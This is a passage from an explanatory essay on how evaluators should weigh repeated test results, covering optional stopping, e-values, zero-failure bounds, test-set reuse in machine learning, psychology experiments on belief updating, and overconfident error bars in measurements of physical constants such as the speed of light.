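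These guarantees are simplest when both hypotheses are exact. "The update changed the score" is not exact, because the change could be of any size. To calculate a ratio, a Bayesian must choose a prior, which spreads probability over the possible sizes. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) accept Rouder's defence for researchers who believe their priors enough to bet on them, but most researchers use a default prior chosen for convenience. One popular default, applied to a fertiliser, implies a more than one in twenty chance that it will make two-metre corn grow to eight metres. Another, for the bias of a coin, implies that it is attractive to take a bet that wins 11 cents if the coin lands the same way at least 99% of the time and loses a dollar if the coin is within one percentage point of fair. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several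 Bayesians who use the prior, and most refused.

In their simulations, de Heide and Grünwald fixed a plausible effect instead of drawing one from the default prior. With a fixed sample size, the calculated odds were only slightly off. When sampling stopped once the calculated odds reached 10 to 1, the experiments that stopped early had calculated odds well above the true ones. Some default priors also depend on the sample size, so a researcher who planned forty plants but looks after twenty-three could use the prior for either number and has no clear reason to prefer one.

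An evaluator who knows how often sound and faulty systems pass a test is in Rouder's position and can stop at any time, but one who relies on a default prior should be more careful. Both need a complete record, because a Bayesian can ignore the reason for stopping only if every result enters the calculation. Suppose an evaluator reruns the strong test from the earlier example until the system passes on the third run, and reports only the pass. The pass appears to favour soundness by 4.75 to 1, but on the full record of two failures and a pass, the evidence is 54 to 1 against soundness. An error statistician needs a complete record too, because the false-positive rate depends on the number of looks. A run log that also notes each time someone analysed the results would serve both schools.

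### Evidence that survives continuous checking

Statisticians have recently developed a measure, the e-value, that has much of what each side wants. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, calls this work the most technically novel development of the period. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains an e-value as the winnings from a bet. An evaluator starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the evaluator can't expect to make money, whatever bets they choose and whenever they quit. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. Formally, an e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

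Suppose a developer promises that a system fails on no more than 10% of runs, and an evaluator bets against this. Each failure multiplies the evaluator's money by 3, and each pass multiplies it by 7/9. If the failure rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the evaluator loses money on average.

| Run | Result | Multiplier | Running product |
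|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Pass | 7/9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | Failure | 3 | 7.0 |
| 4 | Pass | 7/9 | 5.4 |
| 5 | Pass | 7/9 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Failure | 3 | 12.7 |
| 7 | Failure | 3 | 38.1 |

A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that, if the developer's promise is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, even if the evaluator checks after every run and never stops testing. The evaluator can therefore stop after the seventh run and reject the promise with at most a 5% risk of a false positive, or continue testing without correcting for the earlier checks. The product is also the likelihood ratio of a 30% failure rate to a 10% one, so a Bayesian can use it too.

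A standard p-value can be invalid when the decision to collect more data depends on the results so far. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 10%, after which an optimistic boss pays for 30 more patients. A standard p-value for all 80 is now invalid, because a different early result would have ended the trial at 50. Even if the boss changes his mind and the trial stops at 50, the original p-value may be invalid, because a different result would have led to a larger trial. Researchers rarely know what they would have done if the results had been different. With e-values, they can combine the results by multiplying the e-value from the first 50 patients by the e-value from the next 30.

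In exchange for this freedom, an e-value usually requires more extreme data than a p-value from a single planned look with the same 5% risk. The evaluator must also choose each bet before seeing its result. A small product doesn't show that the hypothesis is true, since the evaluator may have bet badly.

Multiplying e-values also requires each bet to be fair given the earlier results, so overlapping tests can cause double counting. If ten near-copies of one test each give an e-value of 3, their product is about 59,000. Their average is 3, and averaging is valid however much the tests overlap. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) presents a method for checking whether AI models understand price charts. The method uses e-values because each query costs money and evaluators often stop early, but it first groups related queries into independent episodes to avoid double counting.

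### What a clean run shows

Many evaluators who keep checking see nothing but passes. If a system fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the "rule of three", n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, so 30 clean runs give a bound of about 10%, 300 give 1% and 3,000 give 0.1%. If the failure rate were 1% or more, 300 runs would all be clean at most 5% of the time. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small failure rate p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

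Optional stopping can invalidate this bound. Some evaluators restart the count after each failure and stop when they reach 300 clean runs in a row. Any system that sometimes passes will eventually produce such a streak. One that fails 1.5% of the time will do so after about 6,100 runs on average, which an automated test might complete overnight. Restarting the count is reasonable if an engineer repaired the fault after the last failure, but otherwise the calculation should include the earlier failures.

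The runs must also differ from one another. If the 300 runs are thirty cases repeated ten times each, and the system always responds to a case the same way, the evaluator has only thirty independent results and the bound is 10%.

Test runs that are easier than real use mislead the evaluator more subtly. Suppose a system fails on 10% of hard cases and never on easy ones. If hard cases make up 20% of real use, the system fails 2% of the time. If they make up only 2% of the tests, it fails on 0.2% of test runs and has a 55% chance of completing 300 without a failure. After such a run, the evaluator would put the failure rate below 1%, when it is actually 2%. If the tests had matched real use, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would have been about 0.2%. The evaluator also needs to define failure before testing, because people easily count a near miss as a success.

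Even perfectly representative tests promise little about the distant future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for some time without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge of it, the chance that it will survive a further period is

time without failure so far ÷ (time so far + further period)

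After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An evaluator relying on testing alone would need a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

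Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure must already have believed something close to that before testing. A team's past record doesn't provide enough support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes.

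Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the repair may be weak evidence about the program after it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish more modest levels of reliability, but they object to treating a few thousand hours without failure as evidence of near perfection.

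### Test sets that developers consult repeatedly

In machine learning, developers measure a model on a test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of its training. A first score on new examples is good evidence of how the model will perform on others like them. The score becomes weaker evidence when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a classifier, each of which is right 80% of the time, and scores them all on the same 1,000 examples. The scores will vary by chance around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 83%, and its advantage will be entirely luck. If the developer then modifies that version and repeats the process, luck will add further to the best score.

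*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a "reusable holdout" that limits how much developers can learn about the held-out test examples. A developer can use the training set freely but can consult the held-out set only through an algorithm. When the developer asks for a score, the algorithm calculates it on both sets. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The developer learns that an apparent improvement was false but very little about which held-out examples exposed it.

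The protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the algorithm can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether reuse had done much harm in practice. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that researchers had used for years, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same for the larger ImageNet collection in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy on the new images was lower by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

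The pattern of these falls doesn't fit years of selection as the cause. Newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, so they should have lost the most. But the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and that on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) adds that accuracy fell by a comparable amount for models older than ImageNet itself, which nobody could have tuned to it. Recht and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 gap to small differences between the old and new images. A slight failure of representativeness therefore seems to have lowered these models' accuracy far more than reuse of the test set did.

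The effect is small partly because competing models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania, Miller and colleagues argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). A hundred similar models offer far fewer chances of a lucky score than the hundred independent versions in the example above.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing hyperparameters by their test scores. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how fast a model learns. In each round, the researchers trained a model with thirty random combinations of settings. They picked the combination that scored best on a separate validation set and the one that scored best on the test set, then compared the test scores of the two.

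Choosing settings on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. It added 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller dataset in which a model must judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. Most of these gains were smaller than the variation between rounds. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 rounds, both methods picked the same settings, so the gain was zero. The ranking of the eight models did not change on CIFAR-10, and on MRPC only two adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapped places.

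The rankings stayed the same because every model received the same advantage. On MRPC, the model DeBERTa beats the model RoBERTa whether developers tune both on the validation set or both on the test set. But RoBERTa tuned on the test set scores 87.1%, while DeBERTa tuned on the validation set scores 86.2%. A reader who compared those two scores without knowing how each developer chose the settings would wrongly conclude that RoBERTa is the better model.

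Fregonara and colleagues also warn that their experiment covers only one search over thirty random combinations. It doesn't include the selection that builds up when many groups use the same test set for years, and a search method that learns from each score could gain more than a random one. They want researchers to report when they have tuned on test data.

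## Laboratory experiments on weighing a series of results

The evaluator who went from 50% to 98% after ten weak passes was hypothetical, as was the size of the error. Psychologists and economists study how real people weigh results by showing them evidence with a known likelihood ratio and comparing their answers with the correct ones. Experiments can also isolate one error at a time. In ordinary testing, an evaluator may misjudge one result, forget another and count a third twice, and nobody can tell afterwards which mistake made the final estimate wrong.

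### Proportions and sample sizes

Most people would take three heads in a row as better evidence of a biased coin than 19 heads and 14 tails. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes an experiment on this intuition by the psychologist Amos Tversky and his colleague Dale Griffin. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin, which tends to favour one side because of slight imperfections. They knew that this coin landed on its favoured side 60% of the time, but not which side that was. They saw twelve sets of results, all with more heads than tails, and judged how likely the coin was to favour heads. The most accurate student would win $20.

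Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A tail cancels a head, so the correct answer depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

| Heads | Tails | Correct confidence that the coin favours heads | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 | 1 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 | 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
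| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students mostly judged by the proportion of heads and took little account of the number of spins. On a logarithmic scale the two should have had equal influence, but the proportion had almost six times as much. The students were therefore somewhat overconfident after a few one-sided results and badly underconfident after many mixed ones. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, the final report on the same project, compares this to noticing how warm a letter of recommendation is without paying enough attention to whether its writer is credible.

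Griffin and Tversky also tested whether people consider how well the evidence fits the rival hypothesis. They asked fifty students about two invented kinds of foreign coin, each of which came in two types. The two types of the first kind landed heads 60% and 25% of the time, and those of the second kind 60% and 50%. The students saw the results of twelve spins and judged which type of coin had produced them.

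| Heads in twelve spins | Rival type lands heads | Correct confidence in the 60% type | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25% of the time | 95% | 65% |
| 7 | 50% of the time | 54% | 55% |
| 10 | 25% of the time | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% of the time | 80% | 85% |

The students' answers depended mainly on how well the results fitted the 60% type. They changed little when the rival changed, even though the correct answer changed a lot. An evaluator who thinks this way will be reassured by a pass because a sound system passes 95% of the time. Sound systems pass the strong test and the weak test equally often, so this evaluator would underrate a pass on the strong test and overrate a pass on the weak one.

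### Overreaction to weak results

Until recently, few experiments had tested how people respond to evidence as slight as a weak pass. Earlier experimenters had never used a likelihood ratio below 1.5 when participants judged a single result that was equally informative whichever way it came out, and they usually found that people reacted too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested weaker evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They recruited 500 people online and told them about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer chose a deck at random and showed the suit of one card from it, and participants stated the probability that it had chosen each deck. Each participant did this twelve times with different decks. In the main version, the two decks were mirror images of each other, and the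 likelihood ratio of a card ranged from 1.02 to 20.

Augenblick and colleagues measure strength by the logarithm of the ratio, as Turing did, so treating a result as twice as strong as it is means squaring its ratio. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They overestimated the strength of cards with ratios below about 1.8 and underestimated the strength of those above it. When the two decks were identical, so that the card gave no information, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%, which suggests that they didn't overestimate weak cards simply because they were reluctant to leave their answer at 50%.

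A pass on the weak test has a ratio of 1.06, well within the range that people overrate. If an evaluator treats each pass as twice as strong as it is, ten independent passes raise their confidence from 50% to about 75%, when the evidence justifies 63%. This 12-point drift is about a third of the drift in the earlier example, where the evaluator treated each pass as more than seven times as strong as it was.

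The evaluator may do more than double the weight of a weak pass. Participants made larger errors in rounds where one deck was nearly balanced and the other wasn't, so that one suit carried more information than the other. The weak test is also uneven, since a failure on it means much more than a pass. If the curve Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the uneven decks also held for the weak test, the evaluator would count each pass about three times over and reach 84%.

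Underreaction to strong evidence adds to overconfidence when that evidence is unfavorable. Suppose ten weak passes precede a failure on the strong test, which has a ratio of 16 to 1 against soundness. Confidence that the system is sound should fall to 10%. If the evaluator doubles the strength of each pass and gives the failure only two thirds of its strength, it will fall only to 32%.

Augenblick and colleagues explain both errors by one process. People know which way a result points but have only a rough idea of how much it should change their belief, so they adjust their estimate of its strength towards a middling value. This makes weak results seem stronger than they are and strong ones weaker. The researchers assume that people pay attention to the result, can easily tell its direction, form a reasonable estimate of its strength, and are at least partly aware that the estimate is imperfect.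 Any of these assumptions can fail. For example, an evaluator who has stopped reading routine passes would underreact to them.

If the explanation is right, people with a more precise idea of a result's strength should make smaller errors. Consistent with this, errors were smaller in later rounds, after participants had practised more, and among people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning. In a follow-up with another 500 participants, errors also tended to be smaller among those who felt surer of their answers. The starting probability in the follow-up varied between a quarter and a half, and the overall pattern was the same. For an evaluator, a more precise idea would mean an estimate of how often faulty systems pass the test.

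Participants could also buy cards before judging the decks. They bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones, given how much each would have improved their answers. Augenblick and colleagues treat this finding as only suggestive. If evaluators choose tests in the same way, they will run too many weak tests and also read too much into each one.

In the card experiment, participants reacted less to several cards than to a single card with the same combined ratio, which complicates the figure of 75%. Griffin and Tversky's students made a similar mistake with long series of spins. An evaluator who updates after each of ten passes may therefore end up more confident than one who reads "ten passes" in a summary, from the same evidence.

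### Basketball games and market prices

Card decks are artificial, and some people may treat questions about them like a mathematics exam. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at various points in a game, and to revise the estimate after the next shot went in or missed. A statistics website supplied the correct probabilities, based on past games. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, and the fans treated it as about 1.6 times as strong as it was. They treated a basket in the last quarter as less than two thirds as strong as it was.

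In real markets, nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, but Augenblick and Rabin's test can still compare movement in beliefs with the reduction in uncertainty. In Betfair prices for about 260,000 sporting events, movement was too large early in a game, when most events mean little for the result, and too small towards the end. Prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had the same pattern between 1996 and 2018. Far from an option's expiry date, the implied beliefs moved back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. The excess movement disappeared about ten trading days before expiry.

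The market evidence is less direct than the card experiment, because the time left before an event stands in for the strength of news, and other errors can also produce excess movement. However, the traders had their own money at stake, so carelessness is a less likely explanation. The market evidence also shows that the small average excess movement Augenblick and Rabin found in Betfair prices can hide larger errors in opposite directions.

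### Several reports from one source

Double counting is a separate mistake, because someone can judge the strength of each report correctly and still combine them wrongly. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking participants to estimate a hidden number from several computers' noisy estimates. In the key condition, participants saw one computer's estimate directly, followed by three reports, each averaging that estimate with one from another computer.

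Suppose the first computer's estimate is 100 and the other three computers all estimate 60. The participant sees 100, 80, 80 and 80. These reports average 85, while the original estimates average 70, because the first computer's estimate influenced every report. Participants knew how the reports worked and could have recovered the original estimates with simple arithmetic. Some corrected for the overlap, but many treated the reports as independent. The error became much smaller when Enke and Zimmermann directed people's attention to the original estimates, which suggests that many of those who made it could do the arithmetic but didn't see that they needed to.

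A team of evaluators could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one engineer watches a system fail, and three colleagues write reports that combine the engineer's account with their own observations. A manager who reads all four reports may count the failure four times. If the engineer had instead watched an impressive success, the same double counting would have raised the manager's confidence.

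### What people remember a day later

An evaluator who weighs a result correctly must also remember it later. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) measured how quickly different kinds of information stop affecting beliefs. Online participants guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review of each of three imaginary products would be positive. For one product they received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they received a story, which was a single review with a description of the customer's experience, such as getting stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third they received no information.

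Participants answered straight away and again a day later. Any difference in how persuasive the stories and statistics were would already have appeared in the first answer. Participants learned nothing new overnight, so memory must account for any later change. On average, the effect on beliefs fell by 33% for stories and by 73% for statistics. At these averages, someone who had moved from 50% to 30% would be at about 37% the next day if they had heard a story, and about 45% if they had heard a statistic.

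In experiments by Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, participants failed to recall stories in 39% of cases and statistics in 73%. Those who correctly remembered which kind of information they had received, and whether it was positive or negative, retained statistics almost as well as stories. Graeber and colleagues attribute most of the forgetting to confusion between similar memories. The gap between stories and statistics widened as the number of products rose from one to three and then to six. An evaluator who has seen pass rates for dozens of similar tests should expect to remember them even less well. Asking participants to imagine a typical review when they first saw a statistic helped them remember it, even though the details they added were fictional.

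Dorst assumed that Haley would forget the evidence but keep her confidence, whereas in this experiment confidence faded along with memory of the evidence. Even when recall had not failed, fewer than 15% of answers were exactly the same on both days. Graeber and colleagues conclude that people partly rebuild their beliefs from what they can remember when asked. The storage model of Fryer, Harms and Jackson, in which an interpretation stays fixed once made, may therefore describe written notes better than memory.

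A story can also keep influencing people who know it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to judge imaginary companies. For each company, participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a story that supported it. They knew there was an even chance that the verdict concerned a different company. They gave an estimate, learned which company the verdict was about, and estimated again. If it was about a different company, they should have returned to their view before seeing the verdict. Their second estimates were still about 1 percentage point away from that view after a verdict alone, compared with 4.2 points after a verdict with a story.

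Forgetting can't explain the difference, since participants had only just learned that the information was irrelevant. In one variation they knew this before they read the story, and it still affected them. More neutral stories had no more lasting effect than bare verdicts, so the effect seems to come from a story's good or bad tone. Participants were also more confident in their estimates after a false story than after a false verdict, although the estimates were further from the truth. About a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

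A shift of 4.2 points is small, but three independent weak passes would justify about the same shift for someone who is 50% confident that a system is sound. If an evaluator hears a dramatic account of a failure and then learns that it happened to a different system, deleting the entry from the log corrects the record at once, but the evaluator's confidence may stay a little too low.

### The most recent result

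In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz tested whether people give too much weight to the latest result in a series. Their 297 participants were German speakers who had never studied psychology. Participants read twenty hypotheses, such as that hungry people are more cooperative than people who have eaten. They judged how likely each hypothesis was to be true, looked at the results of 4 to 12 invented studies, and then judged its likelihood again. The results appeared in order along an arrow, with a green tick for each study that found the effect and a red cross for each that did not. Participants could look at the results for as long as they liked.

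Participants believed in the effect more strongly when the last study had found it than when it hadn't, so they gave the latest study extra weight. This is hard to justify, because they believed that all the studies were of similarly high quality. Schreiner and colleagues point out that favoring the latest study can be a sensible rule of thumb in real science, where it may build on lessons from earlier ones. It can also be sensible for an evaluator whose system has changed since the early tests. If neither the system nor the test has changed, a recent failure is no stronger evidence than an early one.

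Participants changed their beliefs more when there were more studies. In this respect they did better than Griffin and Tversky's students, who paid little attention to the number of spins. But in their main analysis, Schreiner and colleagues found no evidence that people reacted less when the studies were evenly divided.

New evidence can also lead people to discount what they knew before the series began. In another of the coin experiments in Tversky's 1990 report, some students knew before seeing ten spins that a coin had a 90% chance of favouring heads. Five heads and five tails are no evidence either way, so their confidence should have stayed at 90% after that result, but their median answer was 60%. Students who started from a 10% chance and saw eight heads and two tails should have reached 55%, but their median answer was 80%. The students did take the starting probability into account,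 but gave it less than half the influence of the spins.

These results seem to contradict Rabin and Schrag's model, in which early results have too much influence because the evaluator misreads later ones that disagree with them. This may be because a tick or a cross leaves no room for interpretation, whereas an evaluator can misread an odd noise or an unclear answer to fit a first impression. An evaluator could therefore give the newest result too much weight when it is clear and too little when it is ambiguous.

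### Null results and changing standards

Professional researchers seem to undervalue null results, which show no clear effect. For *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) surveyed 480 economists at leading institutions. Each economist read descriptions of four imaginary studies and judged how likely a journal was to publish them. One study tested whether an $8,000 grant helped students from poor families finish a degree. Some economists read that the grant raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points. Both versions gave the same sample size and the same standard error, which measures the precision of an estimate.

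The economists judged studies with null results 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, and rated them lower in quality and importance. The gap in judged chance of publication was similar for journal editors and doctoral students. It did not shrink when the description said that experts had predicted a null result, and it grew by 6.3 points when the description said that they had predicted a large effect.

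Some of this could be reasonable, because a null result can be weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose the grant either has no effect or raises completion by 5.7 points, which was the expert forecast in some versions. With a standard error of 2.9 points, an estimate of 6.6 favours an effect by about 13 to 1, while an estimate of 1.1 favours no effect by only about 3 to 1. But in a second experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked doctoral students and early-career researchers how precise the estimates were. The participants wrongly rated the null results as much less precise, by more than one standard deviation of the ratings, although the standard errors were identical. In the main survey, the economists also judged null studies to be of lower quality when they saw a p-value instead of a standard error.

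An evaluator looking for faults gets a null result when a search finds none. If they treat that result as imprecise, they will learn too little from it, and their confidence in the system will stay too low. But for an evaluator testing whether a repair worked, a null result means that performance did not improve, and dismissing it leaves them too confident in the repair.

A change in what counts as a failure can have a similar effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of coloured dots and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about it and offered money for being consistent. The same shift occurred when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals.

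Suppose an evaluator reports ten faults a week, and engineers repair the most serious ones. As serious faults become rare, the evaluator may begin to report flaws they would have ignored in the first week. They still report ten a week, so the system seems no better, although it has improved a great deal. Each judgement may look reasonable on its own, but the evaluator can detect the change by judging some of the early cases again, mixed in with new ones. With near misses, which the next section covers in discussing the Space Shuttle, people may have the opposite problem of accepting a bad sign too readily.

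### Errors in opposite directions

Together, the experiments suggest that repeated testing affects an evaluator's confidence that a system is sound in different ways depending on the kind of results they see, and doesn't always make them overconfident.

| Error | Effect on confidence that the system is sound |
|---|---|
| Overrating weak passes | Too high |
| Underrating a strong failure | Too high |
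| Overrating weak failures | Too low |
| Underrating a strong pass | Too low |
| Treating an unsuccessful search for faults as imprecise | Too low |
| Calling smaller flaws faults as serious ones become rare | Too low |
| Counting one result several times | Too high if it was a pass, too low if it was a failure |
| Giving the latest result extra weight | Too high after a pass, too low after a failure |
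| Forgetting statistics | Back towards where it started |
| Remembering stories better than statistics | Depends on whether the stories are about successes or failures |

Evaluators are therefore most at risk of overconfidence when they run a long series of easy tests, judge each pass as it arrives, and hear impressive stories about the system. Accident investigators mostly hear about failures, so they risk being underconfident.

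Some of the errors would push an evaluator's confidence in opposite directions on the same results. Ten clean runs on a weak test can be described as ten passes, which people tend to overrate, or as ten searches that found no fault, which people tend to undervalue because they are null results. None of these experiments compared the two descriptions, so they can't show which tendency is stronger. That may depend on what the evaluator set out to find.

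Two errors in opposite directions do not reliably cancel out. In the Betfair data they nearly did when averaged over whole games, but prices still moved too much early in a game and too little near the end. An evaluator has to act at particular moments, such as when a system is due for release, and overconfidence at that moment can affect the decision even if underconfidence at another time offsets it on average.

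### From participants to professional evaluators

Most participants in these experiments were students or people who take online surveys for small payments. They judged coins, cards and imaginary companies for a few minutes or over two days. They had not built the thing they were judging, and their careers did not depend on the answer. A professional evaluator may spend months on a system they helped design, and the experiments don't measure how that changes the errors.

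Professional experience could help. In the card experiment, even a few rounds of practice reduced the errors, and evaluators often know much more about their tests than participants knew about the decks. The quality of feedback probably matters too. Tversky's 1990 report cites studies that found overconfidence among physicians, lawyers, engineers and several other professions, but describes weather forecasters as an exception. Forecasters soon learn whether it rained, but an evaluator who approves a system may wait years to learn whether it was sound, and may never learn that a system they rejected was good.

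Feeling like an expert can be harmful in itself. In the German experiment, people changed their beliefs less on subjects where they considered themselves knowledgeable. That is reasonable if they knew more, but the researchers had found no earlier studies of the hypotheses. Tversky's report also describes an experiment with people who considered themselves experts in either football or politics, but not both. They predicted games and election results, stated their confidence, and then ranked bets that should have been equally good if their confidence was accurate. They preferred to bet on predictions in their own field, which were right about 60% of the time, even though their predictions in the other field were right about 65% of the time and a lottery with the same stated odds would have paid out about 70% of the time.

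The survey of economists comes closest to professional evaluation, since economists read and judge studies as part of their job. But the studies in the survey were imaginary and not the economists' own, and only 3.4% of the economists invited took part. Studies of people who evaluate AI systems, discussed later, involve more realistic tasks.

According to Tversky's report, people who are overconfident about individual answers become much less so, or not at all, when they estimate how many of their answers are right overall. This suggests that an evaluator who is 95% sure of each of twenty verdicts could check that confidence by estimating how many of the twenty will turn out to be wrong. If the estimate is five, they should be about 75% sure of a typical verdict.

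## Case histories of physical constants and the Space Shuttle

Physicists have measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, and NASA flew the Space Shuttle for thirty years, reviewing its condition before each launch. Both groups recorded their findings and how sure they were, which makes it possible to compare experts' confidence with the truth over decades.

### Error bars that were too small

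A physicist who measures a constant reports an uncertainty along with the value. If the uncertainty is right and errors follow a bell curve, about 2% of measurements should miss the true value by more than 2.3 standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, checked old values against more precise later ones and called the share of such misses the surprise index. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, the index was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Henrion and Fischhoff considered this comparable to the overconfidence that psychologists find in the laboratory.

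Thirty years later, Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty.

| Type of measurement | Pairs differing by more than 2 combined uncertainties | Pairs differing by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
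| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

The row for constants covers only seven quantities, and one of them, Newton's gravitational constant, is notoriously hard to measure. Large disagreements are less common without it, but still far more common than the bell curve predicts. Physicists were no better at judging their uncertainties than medical researchers.

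A laboratory often estimates its error by repeating a measurement under controlled conditions. Repetition reveals random variation but not a fault that shifts every reading by the same amount, just as near-copies of one test keep missing the same defect. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, complained that the gap between two laboratories' results was "almost always a large multiple" of the error either had stated. Judging by Bailey's figures, that is too harsh, since 58% of the pairs of constants agreed to within one combined uncertainty. But some faults are very hard to foresee. Bailey describes how physicists at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, worked for five years before discovering that current leaking from a local railway line was disturbing their magnets.

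Experience doesn't seem to correct overconfidence. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) tracked successive measurements of a free neutron's lifetime. The errors shrank over time, but so did the stated uncertainties, and the errors stayed just as large relative to them.

CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the physical constants, prefers not to widen error bars to allow for unknown faults. According to Bokulich and Bocchi in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, wide error bars would hide the discrepancies that lead its members to mistakes in experiments or theories. This makes sense for a physicist who expects to measure the constant again, but an engineer who has to rely on the value now needs error bars that contain the true value.

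### The speed of light

Measured values for the speed of light gathered around a wrong number. If the error bars had merely been too narrow, the values should have scattered widely around the true speed. The values below come from Bokulich and Bocchi and from Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022). The speed has been defined as 299,792.458 km/s since 1983.

| Year | Source | Value (km/s) | Distance from the modern value |
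|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Birge's recommended value | 299,796 ± 4 | +3.5 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1941 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
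| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, compiled recommended values of physical constants for the whole profession. His 1929 figure for the speed of light was correct to within its stated error. After twelve more years of measurements, he had changed it by 20 km/s, to a value that was wrong by four times its stated error. He was as confident in the second figure as he had been in the first.

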